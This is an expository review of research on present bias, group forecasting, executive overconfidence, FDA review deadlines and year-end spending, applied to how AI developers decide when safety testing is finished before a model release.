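Many early experiments on present bias offered people a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Money is a poor test of this bias, because someone who receives it today can spend it next month. Work is a better test, since people feel the effort as they do it. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) studied choices about both money and work.

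Participants in the effort experiment divided tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. The exchange rate varied, so skipping one task on the earlier date might mean doing more or less than one on the later date. The researchers picked one of each person's choices at random and had that person carry it out, which gave participants a reason to take every choice seriously. People assigned about 9 per cent less work to the earlier date once it had arrived, whereas someone without present bias would be expected to divide the work the same way both times. That corresponds to a β of about 0.9, where 1 means no present bias. For choices about money, β was close to 1.

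Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divided money or work between dates. The average β was about 0.95, where 1 means no present bias and lower values mean more. It was close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. Researchers appeared to have reported present bias somewhat too often, and correcting for this raised the effort range to 0.90–0.93. Only nine of the studies measured effort.

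A later experiment found a stronger bias. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, paid people online to transcribe strings of characters over three days. The 80 participants whose choices they analysed took on 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day. The participants predicted a gap of 10 per cent, so they seemed to foresee only part of their bias, though the difference between 14 and 10 was not statistically significant. About 40 per cent showed no present bias about effort.

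In the earlier release example, another week of testing was worth 25 and the delay cost 15, so only a β below 0.6 would reverse the plan to test. More generally, the plan survives if the value of testing exceeds the cost of delay by a large enough margin:

| Source | β for money | β for effort | Margin needed, using β for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | close to 1 | about 0.9 | about 11% |
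| Imai and colleagues, after correction | close to 1 | 0.90–0.93 | 8–11% |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.95–1.09 | 0.70–0.79 | 27–43% |

The margin in the example was 67 per cent, so none of these biases would reverse that decision. Present bias of the size found in most of these experiments would mainly change decisions that were already close.

The bias may be stronger when the consequences are truly immediate. *How Soon is Now?* reports an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, who showed present bias about money only when same-day payments came right after the session rather than at the end of the business day. In many experiments the consequences are also uncertain, because a random draw decides which choice counts. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain. Telling staff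 about a postponement is similarly immediate and certain, whereas lost revenue is more like the money in these experiments, for which the bias is usually weak.

A mild bias could do more damage before testing starts. Suppose building a new safety test takes 10 units of effort, and each day of delay adds 0.5 units. To someone with a β of 0.9, doing the job tomorrow feels like 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45 units, less than the 10 it would take today, so they put it off. If they don't foresee that they will reason the same way tomorrow, they may keep putting it off. After 20 days of delay, the job takes twice as much effort.

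### Decisions in a hurry

Experiments on how time pressure affects risk taking have given conflicting results. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus Fugit*, had people choose between gambles under tight time limits. Time pressure did not change the risks they took with gains, but it made them more cautious about losses. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking*, ran experiments with more than 1,700 people in three countries. Some had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait before answering. The hurried group took more risks with losses and fewer with gains, though the result for gains was less robust. The disagreement about losses is relevant to release decisions because a developer that fears falling behind may see a delay as a loss.

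Even a consistent result would be hard to apply to a launch that is weeks away, because a seven-second limit prevents people from working out an answer, while executives with three weeks have plenty of time to think. Testers may still not have time to gather enough evidence, so even careful reasoning could lead to a bad decision. The experiments are more relevant to the last minutes before an announcement, if an unexpected test result comes in and somebody has to decide at once whether to stop.

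### Expertise and higher stakes

Because researchers can assign deadlines and rewards at random, they can show that these change what people predict or do. The size of the effect may be quite different among expert staff with careers and large sums at stake. Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent poor predictions. METR's programmers were experts, and Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take.

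Larger rewards for accuracy may not help much either. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, and offered some of them more than a month's income for correct answers. Those students took about 40 per cent longer but did little or no better. However, the problems tested biases such as base-rate neglect, not the planning fallacy or present bias.

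A launch also rewards speed rather than accuracy, which can make forecasts worse. In *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions*, Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) found that people who expected a tax refund predicted earlier filing dates than other people did, but filed at about the same time. In a laboratory experiment, participants who were offered money for finishing a task quickly made more optimistic predictions. An incentive to hurry can therefore cause a sincere mistake, and a company in a race may underestimate how long its tests will take partly because it wants them to be short.

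## How groups, managers and firms differ from individuals

Most participants in laboratory studies of bias decide alone, whereas a release decision passes through teams, meetings and several managers. In an organisation, individual errors can cancel out when some people are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but not when everyone shares the same error. Discussion may even make a shared error larger.

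### Forecasts made together

*Collaborative planning and prediction* (Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, 2005) reports three studies in which people forecast when they would finish a group project, first on their own and then after discussing the work. Two studies followed business students starting long course projects, and the third gave groups a puzzle to solve. Individual forecasts were already too optimistic, and discussion, which concentrated on how the work would succeed, made them more so. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005), a short account of the research, adds that people thought about their own skill and their teammates' apparent ability, and that they may also have wanted to seem positive in front of the others.

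The puzzle groups were too optimistic even though the researchers had told them how long earlier groups took. A team that knows its last round of safety tests overran may still agree on too short a schedule after discussing it. Buehler and colleagues suggested collecting individual forecasts and combining them without a discussion. That would remove only the optimism that discussion adds, since the individual forecasts were also too early.

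Groups don't always underestimate how long a task will take. *The planning fallacy and group predictions* (Messervey, 2002), a master's thesis, describes an experiment in which people expected an unfamiliar puzzle to take longer than it did. In a second experiment, people were too optimistic when they knew the earlier completion times and could earn money by finishing quickly. AI developers also have past results to look at and a reward for speed.

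In *Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003) asked twenty software professionals to estimate the work in a real project, first alone and then through discussion in groups of four. The groups' joint estimates were less optimistic than the individual ones and closer to the work the project had required. One likely reason is that the members had different jobs, so each remembered tasks that the others had missed. The result is tentative because the study covered only five groups and one project, but it suggests that a meeting about a test schedule is more useful if it includes the engineer who repairs the test software as well as the people who planned the tests.

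### When groups reason better

Groups usually do better than individuals on problems with a clear answer. Charness and Sutter reviewed economic experiments in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012) and concluded that groups come closer than individuals to the choices game theory predicts for rational, self-interested players. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to half the average. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick 25, but if everyone reasons that way, the best choice is about 12, and so on down to zero. Groups pick lower numbers than individuals, which means they think further ahead.

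People who reason better about their own interests can all end up worse off. In the trust game, one player receives money, say $10, and can pass any of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player passes all $10, both can end up with $15. Conversable Economist's *Are groups more rational than individuals* (2012), a summary by the journal's editor, reports that groups pass on and return less than individuals do. Developers that would all gain from longer testing face a similar problem, so careful discussion inside each company could make them less willing to rely on one another.

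In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) tried to explain why groups reduce some biases and magnify others. They found no simple pattern in the experiments, but showed that much depends on how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision. Suppose 60 per cent of people would choose wrongly on their own. A random group of five that decides by majority will choose wrongly 68 per cent of the time. If one member with the right answer can always convince the rest, the group will choose wrongly only when all five would have done so alone, which happens 8 per cent of the time.

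Kerr and colleagues used the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's list of conditions under which a lone member with the right answer can persuade the rest of the group. The members must agree on how to judge an answer, have enough information to find the right one and recognise it when they see it. The member who has it also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Mathematics problems often meet these conditions, but hiring decisions and risky investments usually don't. In those cases the majority tends to prevail, and a bias that most members share grows stronger.

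In a release meeting, a tester who has found a way around a model's safeguards can demonstrate it, but one who thinks the tests were too easy can only argue the point, and a deadline leaves less time to do so. Release meetings therefore probably deal well with failures that someone can reproduce and badly with doubts about what the tests missed, though no experiment has tested this.

A default rule can counteract the majority. In studies of criminal juries, those that begin evenly split acquit about four times as often as they convict, because the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A release committee could similarly agree to keep testing whenever it is divided. But such a default can weaken for bad reasons. In one experiment that Kerr and colleagues describe, all four evenly split mock juries acquitted a physically attractive defendant, while only three of ten acquitted an unattractive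 one. The samples are small, but a default in favour of testing might also weaken when most members want to launch.

The way a choice is described can also affect groups more than individuals. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of three chose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. Describing the outcomes as gains or losses barely affected individuals' choices, but it did affect the choices of groups that met face to face. When the outcomes were described as losses, a single member who favoured the gamble prevailed over two cautious ones in six of eight groups, and when they were described as gains, a single cautious member prevailed in five of six. This pattern disappeared when the groups communicated by computer. If executives think of a postponement as losing ground to a rival, one advocate of a risky launch may therefore easily persuade the others.

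### A patient plan that the group reverses

A group can behave as though it has present bias even if none of its members does. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of two people who jointly choose the option with the highest combined value to them. One multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for each day of delay, and the other multiplies it by 0.8. On their own, neither would reverse a plan merely because time had passed.

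Suppose two people choose together, and each day's delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other. They can have 10 units of benefit each today or 15 each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the pair, while waiting is worth 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the earlier one is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait. A day later they face the original choice and take the 10 instead.

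The impatient member of a group cares so little about distant benefits that the patient member dominates decisions about the future. Once a benefit is near, the impatient member cares about it a great deal. A sales director, for example, might accept in March that the tests will take all of June, then oppose the plan when June arrives.

Jackson and Yariv proved that the problem goes well beyond adding up values. When members differ in patience and the effects of a choice are spread over several periods, any overall ranking of the options must be inconsistent over time if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply copy one member's. Majority voting has a further problem, as a version of another of their examples shows. Three people vote on plans that bring these benefits:

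| Plan | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 13 |

Suppose three voters are choosing between options A, B and C. One cares only about the first week, another halves the value of a benefit for each week of delay, and the third values all weeks equally. B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C. The outcome depends on which vote comes last, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can decide it.

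Over a few weeks, though, ordinary differences in patience hardly matter. Suppose one executive discounts the future by 10 per cent a year and another by 50 per cent. Together they would discount a week's delay by about 0.48 per cent, whether that week starts now or a month from now. The group would reverse a plan to test only if someone were far more impatient than these two, perhaps because they had to close a funding round or expected to leave soon.

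In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) had 60 people choose between streams of payments on behalf of groups of three whose members differed in patience. Three quarters of the choosers showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. But nobody actually waited for the payments. Jackson and Yariv built each recipient's impatience into the payoffs, and each chooser decided alone. The experiment therefore shows what happens when one person tries to balance the interests of patient and impatient people, which is different from a group giving in to temptation.

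Experiments with real groups have produced conflicting results. For *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) brought 60 people to a French laboratory three times, four weeks apart, to choose between smaller sums of money sooner and larger ones later. Participants were impatient and tended to be inconsistent when they chose alone, but were patient and highly consistent in groups of five that shared their voting intentions and then took a majority vote.

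Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, found the opposite with 425 community health workers in Pakistan. The workers divided their usual household visits between two dates a week apart. They did this a week before the first date and again on that date, both alone and in randomly formed pairs. On the first date, individuals assigned about 9 per cent fewer visits to that day than they had in advance, and pairs assigned 13 per cent fewer. The more present-biased member mostly determined how biased the pair was.

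The French participants made choices about money, which show little present bias in many experiments, and even the earliest payment came a day after the session. The health workers had to do the visits that same day, so they were more like a team deciding whether to start a tedious round of tests this afternoon. But the French groups also discussed their votes and had five members instead of two, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A company can't assume that giving the decision to a committee will be enough to avoid reversals.

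### Managers who are too sure

Senior managers also make large errors, despite having more experience and more money at stake than students. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from executives over ten years. Each forecast included a range that was supposed to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the market's return, but the return fell inside it only 36 per cent of the time. Executives whose ranges were too narrow for the market made a similar error about their own firms' prospects.

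This overconfidence differs from optimism. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, found that finance chiefs' central forecasts were right on average, but that the chiefs were too sure of them. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, a range that catches 36 per cent of outcomes has to be about 2.7 times as wide to catch 80 per cent. A team with the same fault might say that its tests will take between three and five weeks when the evidence supports only a range from just over one week to nearly seven. Even if four weeks is the right average, the tests are much more likely to run past a launch date at the end of week five than the team believes.

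Finance chiefs learn slowly from their forecasting errors. After the market's return fell outside the range they had predicted, they widened their next range by about 7.5 percentage points, according to the paper's figures as quoted by Benefits Canada, a trade magazine. They needed to widen it by another 23.1 points to get it right, and even those with the longest records never got their ranges right. Stock returns are unusually hard to predict, so a testing team may learn faster about its schedules, though probably not about rare catastrophic failures.

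Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, looked for overconfidence in how chief executives of large American companies handled their own share options. A chief executive's job and reputation already depend on the company, so it is usually prudent to cash in options that have become valuable and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate treated executives who kept such options too long as overconfident. Their companies tended to invest more when they had plenty of cash, and less when they would have had to raise money from outside. Malmendier and Tate's *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) found that the odds of a company making an acquisition were 65 per cent higher under an overconfident chief executive.

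Executives might instead hold options because they have inside knowledge or want to reassure investors. Malmendier and Tate found that, on average, the executives had not profited from waiting, which counts against inside knowledge. The measure would be hard to use at a privately held AI developer, where restrictions on selling shares can force even pessimists to hold them.

Managers also knowingly give up long-term value to meet a date. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. About 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if it meant losing a little value.

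Cutting research to meet a target may be a sensible response to incentives, even though it looks like present bias. Investors often treat a missed target as a sign of deeper trouble, so the share price falls and the manager's reputation suffers. A manager who expects that reaction can decide in January to cut research in December if the target requires it. A manager who then makes the cut is following the plan, not reversing it. The survey did not follow executives' plans over time, so it can't show whether any of them had present bias.

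An executive who shortens safety tests to launch before the quarter ends may be making the same calculation. If so, training in better judgement would do little, and a bonus that didn't depend on quarterly results might be much more effective.

### Drug companies with one candidate

Drug development is a closer comparison to AI releases, because companies must repeatedly decide whether a product is good enough to advance. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with younger ones that had not yet developed a successful drug.

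Younger companies were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, to the second, which looks for signs that the drug works. But their second-phase results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs went on to the third phase or won approval. They seem to have continued with weak candidates that an established company would have dropped. If they had advanced more drugs because they were better at picking them, more of those drugs should have done well later.

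Escalation of commitment could explain this, since a small company may have spent most of its money on one drug. Guedj and Scharfstein favoured incentives as the explanation. Abandoning a company's only viable drug may put its managers out of work, while continuing keeps the company alive at the shareholders' expense. Managers with several drugs in development could move staff and money to a better one. The pattern was stronger in young companies with large cash reserves, whose managers could afford to continue.

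An AI developer usually has another model on the way, which should make it easier to drop a weak one. But its models may share architecture, safeguards and training methods, so a serious flaw can threaten the whole product line. A company that earns most of its revenue from AI models would then have more reason to continue with a weak one than a company with a large advertising or software business. This is only an analogy, and an important difference is that a weak drug still has to pass larger trials and satisfy a regulator, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model has passed its tests.

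### Repairs inside the company

Organisations can also correct errors that their members would make alone. *Cognitive Repairs* (Heath, Larrick and Klayman, 1998) collects examples of working practices that do this, whether or not anyone designed them with psychology in mind. At Toyota, workers ask "why" five times when something goes wrong, which discourages them from settling on the first explanation. Similarly, a software manager can correct for programmers' optimism by adding a standard allowance to every estimate. This works even if the programmers remain optimistic, provided that they don't shorten their estimates further because they know about the allowance.

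Two of Anthropic's steps for Claude Opus 4.6 could work in the same way. The company counted every snapshot's scores and had a separate team write a critique. It is unknown whether these steps changed any decision.

Companies find good fixes most easily when the same error keeps happening and they can see the harm it does. A factory that produces faulty parts every day can try a new routine and count the faults next week. An AI developer can do the same with late tests, but a routine meant to prevent a rare disaster may look just as successful if it doesn't work. Under deadline pressure, people may drop that routine first, because nothing bad happens immediately when they do.

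### Why competition may not remove biased firms

Competition gives economists a general reason to doubt that bias matters much in business. If a company keeps making costly mistakes, it will lose customers to its rivals, and investors will move their money elsewhere. The companies that survive will then behave as though their managers had calculated correctly, even if the managers made no such calculation. Milton Friedman made an argument of this kind in 1953.

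The argument works best when mistakes are frequent and quickly lose the company money, and less well when failures are rare. Suppose a developer gains 2 units of profit per release by cutting its tests short, but adds a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would cost it 400. The average loss of 4 units exceeds the gain, so the shortcut is a mistake even if the developer cares only about itself. Yet the developer has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 releases without such a failure. It would then be 40 units ahead of a careful rival, and investors would have reason to think it better managed.

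The argument is even weaker when harm takes years to appear, because by then the people who approved the release may have been promoted and rivals may have copied their methods. If outsiders bear most of the harm, the company might survive even a serious failure, since competition removes companies that lose money, whether or not they cause harm.

It may be more effective against bad schedules, because customers notice when a product is repeatedly late. But a developer can avoid delays either by forecasting more accurately how long its tests will take or by cutting tests until they fit the schedule. Customers who see only the launch date will reward both.

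### What this implies for AI developers

None of these studies took place inside an AI developer, so applying their findings to one is inference. Two officials at Anthropic made the final decision on Opus 4.6, and with so few people, individual errors are unlikely to cancel out at that step. If the findings on health workers in Pakistan apply here, the more impatient of the two may also have more influence.

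Founder control, such as Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes at Meta, could improve or worsen release decisions. Jackson and Yariv's theorem implies that one person with complete control can avoid the inconsistency that comes from combining the preferences of people who differ in patience. But that person's present bias or overconfidence directly affects the decision. A founder also has less to fear from a bad quarter than a hired manager does, and so should find it easier to postpone a launch for safety, though whether they do depends on what they believe about the risk.

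Employees may not supply the missing disagreement. People often join a company because they believe in its product, and those who lose that belief are more likely to leave. The employees who remain would therefore make similar errors. Suppose 16 employees each estimate a risk. If their errors are independent, the error in their average estimate will typically be a quarter as large as one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will be almost three quarters as large, and asking more colleagues will hardly reduce it. Selection can also work in the other direction, because some people join AI companies out of concern about the dangers. Without employee forecasts to compare with results, nobody can tell which tendency is stronger.

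A separate safety team brings in people with a different task, but it also means that only some of the people involved in a decision have certain information. Collins's *Group decision making* describes an experiment in which groups chose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each member's share favoured a worse candidate, the groups rarely chose the best one, although together they still had all the information they needed. People mostly discuss information they all already have, so a worrying result that only the safety team has studied could be lost even if nobody tries to hide it.

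Medvec, Berger and colleagues point out in *Is a meeting worth the time* that time pressure affects which information comes out in a meeting. They recommend collecting information from members privately, so that facts known to only one person and evidence against the favoured view emerge. They also acknowledge that an executive may call a meeting to push a decision through. Private forecasts or an internal prediction market would then give the executive unwelcome information. Written reports sent directly to the decision-makers make findings less likely to get lost, provided the safety team finishes its tests in time to write them.

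## Field data on deadlines and schedules outside AI

Drug regulators often have to decide by a fixed date whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Public records show when they approved each drug and whether it later caused serious problems, so researchers can check whether decisions made close to a deadline turn out worse. Similar records exist for government purchases, construction and software. Unlike most laboratory studies, these records cover experienced people making real decisions.

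### A legal deadline for new drugs

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. A law passed that year let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency had targets to review 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 per cent of "priority" applications within six. Priority applications were for drugs that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments. A 1997 law phased in a ten-month limit for standard drugs.

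Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* that these targets give the agency a reason to hurry only until the deadline. Once a 12-month review runs into its thirteenth month, the drug can no longer count towards the 90 per cent, so the agency gains much less by rushing it.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the rate at which the FDA approved the drugs still waiting. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, that rate was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Priority drugs submitted before the 1992 law showed no peak in month six. For standard drugs, the peak came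 in month 12 under the 1992 law and moved to month ten when the deadline did. That shift is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

Showing that the last-minute decisions were worse is much harder. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with 216 approved at other times. Approval was 3.4 times as likely in those two months. About 7 per cent of the deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons, against 2 per cent of the others. The odds of withdrawal were an estimated 5.5 times as high for the deadline drugs, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8 because withdrawals are rare.

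Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, disputed the finding later that year. The FDA published the data behind their reply:

| Approval date | Drugs | Withdrawn for safety | New boxed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before a deadline | 88 | 5 (5.7%) | 10 (11.4%) |
| Any other time | 226 | 6 (2.7%) | 19 (8.4%) |

A boxed warning is the most serious caution on a US drug label, but the drug stays on sale. Neither difference in the table is statistically significant. If deadlines had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap in withdrawals at least this large about 19 per cent of the time.

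These figures don't refute the original claim, though. The odds of withdrawal were about 2.2 times as high for the deadline drugs, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 7.4, which includes both no effect and the original estimate of 5.5. The two sides had almost the same number of drugs, 313 and 314, but counted different numbers of them as deadline approvals. If just one of the six withdrawn drugs in the bottom row belonged in the top one, the rates would be 6.7 and 2.2 per cent, almost exactly what Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had reported.

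The boxed warnings are weaker evidence than they appear because the ten deadline cases are not all independent. They include two forms of one antibiotic, Trovan, and two similar diabetes drugs, Avandia and Actos, which received their warnings on the same day.

In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the safety analysis with 337 drugs, adjusting for the year of submission, the disease, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The odds of withdrawal were now 6.9 times as high for deadline drugs, and the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high. The withdrawal estimate was still very imprecise, with an interval from about 1.5 to 32. The researchers also ran checks that compared deadline drugs only with drugs that had similar recorded characteristics, and deadline drugs were not significantly safer in any of them.

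FDA officials objected again. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, then used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no association between the timing of approval and either new boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. Priority status and having a boxed warning from the start did predict a new boxed warning. They concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems from the data they have, in which case an extra month of review would not help. But only 11 of the 219 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so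 the study could also have missed a fairly large effect.

Researchers outside this dispute have found some support for a deadline effect. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covered 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (confidence interval about 1.2 to 3.1). Nearly all of these events were boxed warnings and official safety announcements, and three were withdrawals. Products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer safety events than the rest, so a fast review is not necessarily careless. Some drugs are probably easier to judge, and reviewers finish those early.

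The 1992 law doesn't seem to have made drugs less safe overall. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after it. A deadline effect is still possible, because the law also paid for more reviewers, who may have offset it. Similarly, a company that gives its safety team a firm deadline and twice the staff might get better tests overall, even if the team does its worst work in the final week.

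Deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs, and they probably led to somewhat more safety warnings. The evidence on withdrawals comes from too few drugs to be conclusive. Nobody assigned approval dates at random, so the drugs that reached the last two months of a review may have been riskier in ways that databases don't record.

### What gets cut at the end of a review

If last-minute reviews are worse, one likely reason is that reviewers usually settle the label's wording, including doses and warnings, at the end. In a 2003 government survey that Carpenter and colleagues cite, some FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush the labels and left too little time to consult outside advisers. The researchers also found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. They found weaker evidence that committees were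 rarest for approvals just before a deadline.

An AI developer has similar work at the end of its schedule, because it can't finish the safeguards or write the instructions for safe use until it knows what the model can do. A late start therefore threatens this work more than it threatens the first round of tests.

The FDA's behaviour before a deadline looks more like a response to incentives than like bias. The agency's budget depended on meeting its targets, and Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all weigh in when a deadline approaches. Even a reviewer with perfect judgement would feel pressure to decide on time, because missing the date brings immediate, public criticism, while a poor decision may go unnoticed for years.

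A regulator can also speed up drug development without imposing a deadline. Since 2012, the FDA has given some promising drugs a "breakthrough" designation, which gives their makers much closer contact with senior officials during the trials. Chandra, Kao and colleagues, in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, estimated that the designation shortened the last stage of development by 24 per cent. They found no increase in reported harms per patient, but counted only harms reported within three to five months of approval. Of the 11 withdrawn drugs on the FDA's list, six had been on sale for more than three years before withdrawal.

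### Surges in December and before holidays

Regulators approve unusually many drugs in December, and legal deadlines can't explain why. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined more than three decades of approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the US and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but those elsewhere did not. Approvals in the Asian countries rose before Lunar New Year, although that evidence was weaker and Japan celebrates the new year on 1 January.

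Cohen and colleagues found no regulator in the study with a formal quota for the calendar year. The FDA reports its output by financial year, so a quota there should have produced a surge in September, when that year ends. Legal deadlines run from the day a company files its application, and they differ between countries. The researchers therefore think regulators treat the end of a month or year as a natural time to finish pending work.

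The drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than others approved for the same disease in the same year. Those approved at month-ends showed a similar increase. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10 per cent more reported adverse effects.

Cohen and colleagues tested the main explanations for these results other than haste. The December increase remained after they adjusted for the number of prescriptions, which matters because a drug attracts more reports when more people take it. Regulators also did not appear to save their hardest cases for the end of the year. The December drugs were no more likely than others to have an unusual chemical structure or to act on a new target in the body, and their reviews had not taken unusually long.

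The researchers also checked whether drug companies time their applications so that risky drugs come up for decision in December, when reviewers are busiest. A company could do this by filing a standard application in February, ten months ahead, or a priority one in June. The researchers used filing dates for American drugs to work out when each decision was due, and found no cluster in December. Drugs due in December had, if anything, slightly fewer reported problems, while those that regulators approved in December had more.

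These checks do not rule out that reviewers put off borderline decisions until the end of the year, because a drug with a familiar structure can still have borderline trial results. The results for holidays are also less convincing than those for December. American drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had far more adverse effects, which fits the theory. But in the same data, drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year had about two thirds more reported deaths, although few Americans take a holiday then and approvals outside Asia fell that week. Haste is unlikely to explain that result, which suggests that comparisons based on single weeks can produce false alarms.

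Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated the deaths involved at about 1,400 a year. About 77 drugs won approval each December in the US and the EU, and a typical drug had about 1,200 reported adverse effects, so an extra 20 per cent comes to roughly 18,500 reports a year. In the American data, 7.6 per cent of reports concern a death. Other assumptions gave totals as high as 9,000. A report shows only that somebody suspected a drug, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher if many cases go unreported.

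The researchers acknowledge that even if the harm is real, the effect on public welfare is unclear, because they could not measure how many patients benefited from the drugs. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hastier review might do more good than harm. The same is true for an AI model that would be useful to millions of people. Still, a regulator that is too strict should relax its standard all year rather than just before Thanksgiving. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting how many drugs a regulator can approve in one month, or putting year-end approvals in a "holding tank" for a second look.

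Regulators' rush to approve drugs at the end of each month is the best evidence outside the laboratory that a date can influence a safety decision even when the date has no formal consequences. Bias may not be the only cause, because regulators get credit for approving drugs. Their leaders publicise the annual totals, while a rejected drug leaves no visible record of the people it would have harmed. Those rewards explain why a rushed regulator approves a drug instead of rejecting it, but not why it hurries at the end of every month.

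### Budgets that expire

A deadline can also lower quality even when everyone involved behaves sensibly. US federal agencies lose much of the money they haven't committed by the end of the financial year. Because an agency can't predict everything it will need, it keeps some money in reserve. If no emergency comes up, it has a few weeks in September to spend the reserve, and may buy things it would have considered poor value in March.

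In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Liebman and Mahoney found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the financial year as in an average week. Among 686 large IT projects, worth about $130 billion in total, those that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times lower odds of a higher quality rating, depending on the analysis. The Department of Justice had special permission to keep some unspent money for later IT projects, and its year-end projects showed no such drop in quality.

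That exception suggests that the rule was responsible more than anybody's poor judgement. The incentive was real because the money did disappear on 30 September, just as the incentive is real for executives who cut research to meet an earnings target.

The ratings may have been low because agencies had money to get rid of and picked less useful projects, or because they picked reasonable projects but planned them too quickly. Only the second explanation has a close parallel in safety testing, so the study is better evidence that expiring rewards distort decisions than that hurried checks miss problems.

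### Large projects that overrun

Schedules and budgets for construction and IT projects can be very wrong even when professionals prepare them. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues Holm and Buhl, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. Forecasts had not become more accurate over the 70 years the data covered.

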